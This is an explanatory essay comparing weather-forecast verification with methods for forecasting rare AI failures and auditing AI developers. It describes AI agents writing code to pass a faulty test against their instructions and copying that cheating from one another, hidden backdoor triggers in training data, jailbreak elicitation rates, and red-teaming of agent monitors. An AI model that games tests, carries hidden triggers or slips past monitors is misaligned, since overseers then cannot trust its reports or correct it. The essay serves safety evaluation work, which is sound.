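| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

The score rises by 0.41 each time the number of queries grows tenfold, which is the same as multiplying −ln p by two-thirds. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would very probably see no failures, yet the line predicts that the worst of a million queries will fail about 7% of the time. This forecast is sensitive to the slope. If the factor were 0.6 instead of two-thirds, the predicted rate would be 14%, and if it were 0.75, the rate would be 2%.

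To test the method, the team generated large sets of queries asking for harmful information and used random samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which are now old. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

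For comparison, Jones and colleagues also fitted a log-normal curve using the mean and spread of all the test queries, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time. Most queries are far from failing, so they dominate such a fit, much as ordinary days dominate a weather model's average score. In forecasts of how many queries would have a high chance of producing a telltale keyword, the log-normal curve's typical error grew from a factor of about 2,000 with 100 test queries to about 11,000 with 1,000. The straight-line method's error fell slightly, from about 7 to 6.

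An error of a factor of ten can still be too large for making a decision. If a developer should add safeguards whenever a risk exceeds 1%, a forecast of 0.5% that could be wrong by a factor of ten either way doesn't show whether they are needed. Some errors were also much larger. The average error in the main test was 1.7 powers of ten. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that such an error would make little practical difference, because the team usually measured the chance of one exact sentence. In a smaller test that counted any useful answer, the average error was a factor of only about 1.5.

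The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, where the queries were 100,000 different sets of background instructions. Its average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal curve. In the cases that matter most, where no test query had reached 50%, the two errors were closer, at 14 and 18 points respectively.

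Forecasts need to cover the total risk across all queries as well as the single worst query, because small probabilities add up. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will do so. The team also forecast this total risk from 1,000 test queries. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 20, compared with about 300 for the log-normal curve.

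### Measuring a small probability without thousands of samples

Fitting the straight line requires an elicitation probability for each query, and measuring a small one directly takes many sampled answers. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, 500 answers have a 95% chance of containing no failure. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.6%, which is 60 times the true probability.

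Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling instead. They draw answers from a version of the model made likelier to misbehave, then correct for the difference. If p(x) is the original model's probability of giving answer x, q(x) is the altered version's, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, the estimate from k answers is

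(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered version are harmful, and the altered version is 2,000 times as likely as the original to give each of them. Each harmful answer counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so the original's estimated failure rate is (100/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original would probably include no harmful ones.

On tests of harmful requests, flattery and made-up facts, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Meteorologists have a similar technique called rare-event sampling. They run many simulations of a physics-based model, drop those that aren't heading towards the extreme event, and make slightly altered copies of those that are. They keep track of the copying so that they can recover the event's true probability. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather*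 describes using a machine-learned model to choose which simulations to copy.

Importance sampling is right on average provided the altered version can give every answer the original can, but an estimate from a small sample can still be far off. Suppose half of the original model's failures are of a kind that the altered version produces only once in 100,000 answers. A sample of 500 will almost certainly contain none of them, and the estimate will be half what it should be. Grading errors also have a large effect. In the example above, harmless answers are less common in the altered version, so each has a weight of about 1.25. If a grader wrongly flags one of them as harmful, the estimate rises by 0.0025, which is 25 times the true probability.

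Testing a model once per request can miss most of the requests it would answer harmfully if asked many times. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so a single answer per request couldn't distinguish the two models. The safest of the five, Olmo-3-7B, went from 0.3% to 18%.

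Seemingly harmless changes in wording could shift a request's risk by several powers of ten, so a precise estimate for one wording may poorly predict the risk of another. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling to measure the risk of each test query, then use extreme value theory to predict the average and worst risk among queries they haven't tried.

### Weather models that never saw a strong cyclone

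Extending a trend line to rarer cases assumes that they resemble the more common ones enough for the pattern to continue. Climate scientists tested a version of this assumption by removing strong storms from a weather model's training data.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained five versions of NVIDIA's FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. The first version used all the data. The second left out all data from times when a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or above existed anywhere, which removed a quarter of the data. The third left out the same amount at random but kept every strong cyclone. The fourth left out strong cyclones only in the western Pacific, and the fifth only in the North Atlantic.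 The team trained each version five times from different starting points and tested the resulting 25 models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The versions trained on all the data or with random data removed forecast the storms' strengthening fairly well. The version trained without strong cyclones failed consistently. A storm is stronger when the pressure at its center is lower, and in the team's data Category 5 meant less than 970 hectopascals. This version's training data included nothing below 988 in the tropics, and its forecasts barely went below 980. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. A forecaster relying on it would have expected a moderate hurricane, with no sign in the output that anything was wrong.

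The usual measures of accuracy didn't reveal the problem either, because all three versions scored about the same on global weather, weaker storms and the paths of strong storms. An AI model that does well on ordinary tests might similarly fail in conditions the tests leave out.

The two versions that were each trained without strong cyclones from one ocean did much better. The version trained without strong western Pacific storms still forecast that Category 5 storms there would intensify, and it matched the version trained on all the data for 3 of the 13. It had apparently learned from similar storms in other oceans. This seems to work only when the storms share a mechanism. Every version was also trained on winter storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as a Category 5 cyclone's, but those storms didn't help because they get their energy in a different way.

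In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) attribute GraphCast's success with Dubai's 2024 rainfall to "translocation", which means learning from events in other places rather than extrapolating from weaker ones. But GraphCast did worse on five other storms that brought 90 to 100 millimeters of rain in 12 hours. Five days ahead, it forecast only 30 to 60 millimeters, even though its training data included similar storms with as much as 126, so seeing an extreme in training is not enough. Part of the cause is that forecasts are smoother at longer lead times. Five days ahead, FuXi's forecast for Dubai was below the area's training maximum of 33 millimeters, but one day ahead it reached 44, so rarity alone can't explain the earlier underestimate.

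These experiments don't prove that machine-learned models can never extrapolate. The cyclone study retrained one fairly early model on one type of storm, and Wikner's models did produce heat waves rarer than any they had seen. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* reports a similar success with rain. Its researchers withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, and their model still generated storms more extreme than any left in its training data. However, they started it from each withheld storm's initial rainfall and set it to produce an extreme storm.

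The cyclone study suggests a stricter test for forecasts of AI failures. Jones and colleagues split their queries at random, so they predicted the same kinds of queries as they measured. This resembles the version of FourCastNet that had data removed at random and did well. The stricter test would remove one whole kind of query, such as every request framed as fiction or written in a certain language, fit the line to the rest, and check whether it predicts the worst of the removed queries. If the line fails for several kinds, each removed in turn, the developer has little reason to trust it for a kind nobody has thought of.

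### When real requests differ from test requests

The rule of three, the straight line and importance sampling all assume that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. Suppose a developer runs a million tests without a failure. The rule of three gives an upper bound of three failures per million. In real use, however, one request in 1,000 is of a kind missing from the tests, and 5% of those lead to a failure. The service will then have about 50 failures per million requests, far above the bound. Another million tests of the same kinds, also without a failure, would lower the bound to 1.5 per million, but the actual failure rate would still be about 50 per million.

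Jones and colleagues didn't study such shifts. They hope that past requests will often represent future ones, and suggest drawing test queries from earlier use or a small trial release. That hope is reasonable for accidental failures, since a service's users probably don't change their habits suddenly, but much less so for attackers, who look for whatever the developer didn't test. Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to track the highest elicitation probabilities after release. A developer could then recalculate the line every week and tighten its safeguards if the line steepened.

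Jones and colleagues' forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as their test, while a large service can handle billions of requests a day. They think the line should extend that far with only slightly more extrapolation, but nobody has tested this. Each tenfold increase in queries also gives rarer kinds of request a chance to appear, so the two assumptions tend to fail together.

### A different cause beyond the end of the record

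Extreme value theory also requires a smooth tail, meaning that the largest events follow the same pattern as other large events. This assumption can fail if a different mechanism causes the largest events.

Suppose that thunderstorms caused every value in the town's 50-year record of wettest days, but that a hurricane brings 400 millimeters of rain in one year out of 100. There is a 61% chance that 50 years will contain no such hurricane. A Gumbel distribution fitted to the thunderstorms would match the whole record very well, but it would give a return period of about seven billion years for 400 millimeters. Engineers can fit separate curves to thunderstorms and hurricanes, but only if they know that hurricanes reach the town.

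For an AI model, the equivalent of the hurricane might be a hidden trigger. Suppose someone has tampered with the training data so that a certain phrase makes the model misbehave every time. Queries without the phrase would give a smooth line, and nothing about their scores would point to the trigger. The same could be true of a model that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do something that tests never offer. (This application is an inference, since Jones and colleagues tested neither case.)

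A developer can fit the line to the top ten of 1,000 queries, then run 100,000 and check whether the worst ones fall on it. Points above the line suggest a heavier tail or a second cause. The developer can also read the ten highest-scoring queries. If nine are role-play and one is a strange string of characters, a single line through all ten probably mixes two mechanisms. These checks can expose a bad fit within the range of the test, but they can't rule out a separate cause that begins beyond it, so it is still worth searching for triggers directly even when the line looks perfect.

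### When one failure leads to others

The rule of three also assumes that cases are independent. Copies of one AI model have the same weights, so they share the same weaknesses, and a newly published trick may work on all of them within hours. Agents that work together can also copy one another's failures.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, gave AI agents programming problems in which correct code would always fail one of the automated tests because that test was faulty. The instructions told agents not to work around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified, so writing code designed to pass the faulty test counted as cheating. Among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna alone, 7% cheated.

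Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see six neighbors' code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds.

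The comparison of 44% and 2% doesn't by itself prove that agents copied each other, because neighbors work on the same problem and might cheat for the same reason. Vaid's controlled experiments provide better evidence. In one, agents saw records of teammates' work that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. Cheating rose from 44% when the record contained no accepted cheats to 96% when it contained one. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated.

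Networks like these can make a test result look much more precise than it is. On the second problem, none of 3,055 submissions involved cheating. If we treat them as independent cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the cheating rate. But all of them were for one problem, and on another problem the same kind of agent cheated up to 30% of the time. An evaluator who tested only the second problem would have been wrong about the other by a factor of about 300.

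Statisticians have a formula for how much information is lost when cases come in groups. If groups have m members and the correlation between two members of a group is ρ, then n cases give the average rate about as precisely as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases would. With 256 agents in a network and a correlation of only 0.05, a network is worth about 19 independent agents. The same arithmetic applies to heat records in neighboring grid cells.

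Dependence also changes how many agents may cheat at once. Suppose 1% of agents cheat on average. If they act independently, a network of 256 will usually have two or three cheaters and practically never 50. If cheating spreads, the same 1% could mean that 29 networks out of 30 have no cheaters and the other has about 77. A developer who tested ten such networks would have a 71% chance of seeing no cheating among 2,560 agents. The rule of three, applied to the agents, would then suggest a rate below 0.12%, although the true rate is 1%. Counting networks instead gives a sounder upper bound of 26% on the share of networks with an outbreak.

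Vaid's results may not apply everywhere. Most of the experiments, including the networks, used one model, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Some agents cheated even without a planted agent. In teams with an empty record, 33% cheated in the first round, which Vaid traced to one sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a direct comparison, 30 of 68 agents cheated with that sentence and 4 of 68 without it. So a failure rate measured under one set of instructions may not hold if a single sentence changes.

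Agents can also spread good behavior. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheaters after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. A developer that plans to use agents in teams should therefore test whole teams, with the same instructions, shared records and warnings as in real use, and count each team as one case. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of teams have an outbreak would take about 60 teams, all without an outbreak, or more than 15,000 agents at 256 per team.

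## Who keeps the record and who checks it

If a developer reports that it tested 60 teams of agents and saw no outbreak of cheating, readers need to know whether it tested exactly 60, or tested 80 and left out the ones where cheating spread. No formula can show this, so readers have to judge the report by who kept the record and whether anyone else could check it. Weather services have had working solutions to this problem for decades, while AI companies are still negotiating theirs with outside evaluators.

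### How weather services report their own errors

The World Meteorological Organization, the UN agency for weather, sets common standards for forecasting centers and has a joint working group on verification research. Without shared rules, a center could pick the region, season or baseline that made its forecasts look best.

ECMWF publishes a short, fixed list of headline scores for its own forecasts and tracks them from year to year. One score is how many days ahead it can forecast the large-scale pressure pattern before agreement with the outcome drops below a set level. Keeping the list fixed makes a bad year hard to hide. But McGovern and colleagues point out that ECMWF's standard framework uses broad measures and no specific test cases, so good scores are weak evidence of how well it will forecast any particular flood or heat wave.

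The National Hurricane Center reports its forecast errors every year. Its report on 2025 shows that DeepMind's model beat the official track forecasts at most lead times, and that the center missed its target for 48-hour wind forecasts. The center also produces the best tracks, the storm records it checks its forecasts against, so in a sense it marks its own work. This is tolerable because the forecasts and the best tracks are both public, so anyone who doubts the reported errors can recompute them.

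Archives make such checks possible for newer models too. According to McGovern in *Building Trust in AI models for Extreme Weather*, a WMO project is building a one-year archive of operational forecasts from machine-learned models. Researchers will be able to apply scores devised after the forecasts were made. Real-time competitions such as ECMWF's AI Weather Quest also set a deadline. Teams submit probabilities for the weather several weeks ahead, and the organizers score every team against the same data once the weather has happened.

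No independent benchmark yet shows which machine-learned weather models are good enough for real decisions, according to *BEACON*, a project of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NSF NCAR). The project will compare these models side by side with physics-based ones, using verification software that many forecasting centers already share.

### What the 2025 workshop asked for

In October 2025, more than 200 experts at a workshop hosted by Canada's environment ministry discussed how to evaluate machine-learned models before weather services put them into operation. WMO reports that they called for fair, transparent scores and for practical tools that detect unrealistic or physically inconsistent forecasts. A model can have a small average error and still produce a combination of wind and pressure that the atmosphere could not sustain. NSF NCAR similarly checks whether a model conserves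 mass, energy and moisture.

After the workshop, the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project drew up a common plan for testing both kinds of model on one global dataset. The plan covers ordinary skill scores, physical consistency, extreme events, tropical cyclones and performance by region. The project wants better verification in places that global studies often neglect, such as Africa, South Asia, South America and the polar regions, because a good world average can hide poor performance in all of them. It also wants to keep test data separate from training data. WMO expects the results to support future verification standards for its members.

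These are requests and plans, so a weather service could still adopt a model that had not met them. But the experts, including people from the forecasting centers that the results will affect, agreed on a shared test for competing models.

### How Extreme Weather Bench chooses its cases

*Extreme Weather Bench*, published in May 2026, is a more detailed attempt at common rules. It draws its cases from 2020 to 2024, years that developers often leave out of training. The cases cover heat waves, major freezes, days with severe thunderstorms, tropical cyclones that reach land, and atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air that can bring heavy rain. McGovern aims for more than 30 cases per category, although five years don't always contain that many.

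The team found candidate events in official databases, news reports and research papers, then applied fixed definitions. For a heat wave, the temperature must stay above the 85th percentile for that place and time of year for at least three days. The team starts with a box around a city such as Seattle and moves each side outward one degree at a time, until fewer than half of the grid points along that side meet this definition. Because a fixed rule sets the box, nobody can redraw it to favor a model that did well in one corner.

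A collection containing only disasters would favor models that always forecast disaster. McGovern and colleagues therefore added "marginal" cases, including a random sample of large regions where the temperature stayed between the 16th and 84th percentiles for at least five days. In the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave, AIFS was the only machine-learned model to beat the physics-based HRES on peak temperature at every lead time, and no machine-learned model beat HRES on the overnight low. On the marginal temperature days, all the machine-learned models did better than HRES. But on marginal thunderstorm days they generally forecast too much severe weather, which testing only on outbreaks would not have revealed.

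The protection is incomplete because the set has no marginal cases for cyclones or atmospheric rivers. Every cyclone in the set reached land, so the evaluation would not penalize a model that wrongly forecasts landfall for storms that stay at sea.

The team checks forecasts against direct observations where it can. A report confirms that a tornado happened, but tornadoes can go unreported, so the team uses individual reports to count only hits and misses. It estimates false alarms separately, from smoothed maps of where the reports cluster.

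Two of the main authors work at Brightband, which produced some of the forecasts in the test, and McGovern advises the company. That could be a conflict of interest, but the code and most of the data are public, so a competitor who doubts the results can rerun the comparison.

### Why outsiders can trust the record

These arrangements work mainly because forecasters commit to their forecasts before the outcome, everyone follows the same rules, nobody drops cases afterwards, and the organization publishes the results even when they embarrass it.

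Without the third habit, someone could make either of two models look better by choosing a single run, as McGovern's figures for Hurricane Ida in 2021 show. In the run started at midnight UTC on 28 August, HRES put the storm's Louisiana landfall 133 km from the true location, while the machine-learned Pangu-Weather was off by 73 km. In the run started 24 hours later, HRES was off by 8 km and Pangu-Weather by 79 km.

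The NHC and ECMWF both grade their own forecasts. Independence matters less here than one might expect, because the weather is public and other people can repeat the calculation to check the grades. AI evaluators seldom have that advantage, so they depend much more on who does the checking and on what terms.

### METR's changing terms at Anthropic

The nonprofit METR published several reviews of Anthropic's work in the autumn of 2026, and the company's power over the text differed between them.

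| Published | Subject | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Could review and edit METR's draft |
| 20 October | Misalignment section of the August risk report | Could veto publication or redact any part |
| 5 November | AI research section of the same report, and the pace of research | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

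METR (2026) did the September evaluation unpaid. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto does damage even when nobody uses it, because readers can't tell whether a missing review was suppressed or never written.

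Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a stronger arrangement on 15 October. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with access much like an employee's, and the company can't veto their reports (Boero, 2026: *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. It compares the evaluators to examiners who work inside banks, but the law gives bank examiners their access, while METR's depends on an agreement with the company.

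Narrow grounds for redaction can cover a lot of evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't repeat the analysis. The same problem would arise if the NHC published its average error but withheld most of its forecasts.

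OpenAI announced a similar scheme in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if the model goes on sale before the findings are published.

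### A risk report that understated the speed-up

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up in its research below 2, the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR, which got 1.97 from the company's own figures, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

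The public statement may have been literally true, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But the report handled uncertainty badly. If the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.2 (an invented figure), the chance that the true value was above 2 would be about 44%. Anthropic's suspicion that the estimate was too high would lower that chance somewhat. But a forecaster who privately gives a 30% or 40% chance of frost should not announce that there will be none, a forecast Murphy would have called inconsistent.

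Outsiders reading only the public version could not have found this, so the case is good evidence for giving evaluators private access. It also shows that the process is slow, because the correction came about three months after the report.

In the spring, METR (2026) had raised a related problem in its review of Anthropic's February report. It wrote that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also wrote that the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. By November that possibility was the main issue. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had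 not seen the unredacted version.

### What AI evaluation has and what it lacks

Outside evaluators now publish unflattering results, the practice that AI evaluation has most clearly adopted from meteorology. Besides the two critical reviews of Anthropic, METR lists tests in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. The staff found new weaknesses at both companies.

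Common rules exist only in outline. The closest example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot that examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same four weeks. The report states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But it covered one type of risk once, and each developer still writes its own thresholds and decides when to change them.

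Keeping every case is harder, because outsiders don't know how many cases there are. METR's dated list of publications can't include evaluations that a company ran and never mentioned. Leaving cases out can also change a conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. Including the internal models undermines that argument and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

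The record most lacks forecasts fixed before the outcome. OpenAI has registered predictions of misbehavior rates, but most verdicts on dangerous capabilities have no date or probability that anyone could check later. Other forecasts are informal. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That forecast is useful because it now looks wrong, but nobody is responsible for keeping it or for collecting the forecasts that turned out well.

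More access alone won't fill these gaps. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Rerunning such a test is the closest AI equivalent to recomputing a hurricane forecast's track error.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

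AI developers have a reasonable objection to open records. A weather service loses little by publishing its errors, but a detailed account of why an AI model improved could help a competitor, and details of what it can do in biology could help an attacker.

The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on favored tiered disclosure, in which a body's legal mandate and security clearance determine how much it sees. They suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to outsiders than its exact numbers, which are also more sensitive. Mowshowitz would accept Anthropic's redactions if METR's report could not be released without them, but he wants Congress to obtain the full version, which would make Congress a separate tier.

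Tiered access to the record protects secrets but limits public checking, since most people would have to trust the few who see everything. Giving redactions an expiry date could reduce this problem. For example, a forecast of the next model's score is commercially sensitive in March but may be harmless in June, once the model is on sale.

A developer can also commit itself to a forecast without revealing it, by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. Nobody can work backwards from the code, but when the developer later releases the text, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that not a word has changed. The text needs a long random string in it, because otherwise a competitor could try every percentage from 0 to 100 until one matched. The developer must also announce in advance when it will open each sealed forecast. Otherwise it could seal a 5% forecast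 and a 60% forecast of the same event and open whichever turned out better. (Jackson and colleagues don't discuss sealed forecasts, so this proposal is an inference.)

Companies may also keep quiet because they fear lawsuits. Jackson and colleagues propose legal protection for those who disclose a risk in good faith before they have fixed it. They also propose a neutral body, neither government nor industry, to collect reports. This body would be modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which arose because companies were reluctant to share data directly with regulators.

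### Few developers and a reason to look good

Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, whereas aviation has many airlines, so removing the company's name from an AI incident report would often fail to hide who sent it. Having so few companies also limits the evidence and gives each one a lot of influence over any common rules. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop liked the idea of a body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that would combine several independent risk models, but they warned that the panel's need for consensus has exposed it to political pressure. AI developers would have strong commercial reasons to press for low risk estimates.

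Few organizations evaluate AI models. METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a type of danger it tends to miss could go unnoticed at both companies.

Conflicts of interest are the other weakness. Jackson and colleagues report the view that an organization should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. By that standard, METR's position is good but imperfect. It worked unpaid on Mythos 5.1, and by August it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not have to rely on any one developer's fees. But in 2025 it recommended changes to OpenAI's safety experiments on the open-weight gpt-oss models, and it is now one of OpenAI's assessors. The recommendations were public and concerned older models, so this conflict is mild. A consulting firm such as Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, would have a more serious conflict if it also earned money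 from selling the developer's products.

Jackson and colleagues suggest having developers produce the basic risk models and having outsiders challenge those models with independent information. They also mention assigning evaluators at random, so that a developer can't choose the most lenient one. These proposals are sensible, but nobody has yet tested them on AI companies.

Scoring forecasts would give developers an incentive to game the scores. A developer could list 50 things its model obviously can't do, forecast a 1% chance of each, and earn an excellent Brier score. It could also make its forecasts come true by giving testers too little time. Outsiders should therefore choose some of the questions, compare every forecast with a baseline, and fix the testing effort in advance.

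### The minimum entry in an evaluation register

A public register could combine these practices. Jackson and colleagues observe that thresholds set in advance need simpler and more repeatable models than exploratory research does, which is a reason to keep the register's entries short. The example below is invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Number and filing date | Entry 147, 11 January 2027 |
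| Model | Weights identified by a hash, misuse filters off |
| Event | Outside testers get the model to complete all ten steps of a specified simulated attack in at least 2 of 20 attempts |
| Condition | Testers have 200 hours and may use any tools then available |
| Deadline | 11 January 2028 |
| Probability | Developer 10%, outside assessor 20% |
| Baseline | 15%, from comparable older models |
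| Main assumption | The grader passes no more than 1% of failed attempts |
| Tester and judge | Two organizations drawn by lot, with no other business with the developer |
| Withheld | Details of the attack, until 11 January 2029 |
| Outcome | Yes, no or never tested |

The hash of the weights lets testers confirm a year later that they have the same model. The main assumption is recorded because Jackson and colleagues propose that the people maintaining a risk model track what each number depends on. If someone discovers in June that the grader marks 5% of failures as passes, everyone can see which entries are in doubt. The developer may revise its 10% figure at any time, but the new figure goes below the old one in the register and both are scored.

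If four developers each released three models a year and filed ten entries for each, the register would gain 120 entries a year. For events with about a 30% chance, it would take less than four months to collect the 37 cases needed to expose a forecaster who always says zero. Collecting enough cases would take two and a half years for 5% events and more than 130 years for 0.1% events, even if all the cases were independent. The register could therefore support calibration audits of fairly common events quite soon, but not of the rarest.

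"Never tested" has to be a permanent outcome in the record. Otherwise, a developer that controls access could erase an awkward forecast by letting its deadline pass. If a third of one company's entries ended that way and almost none of another's did, readers would learn something about the first company even without any scores.
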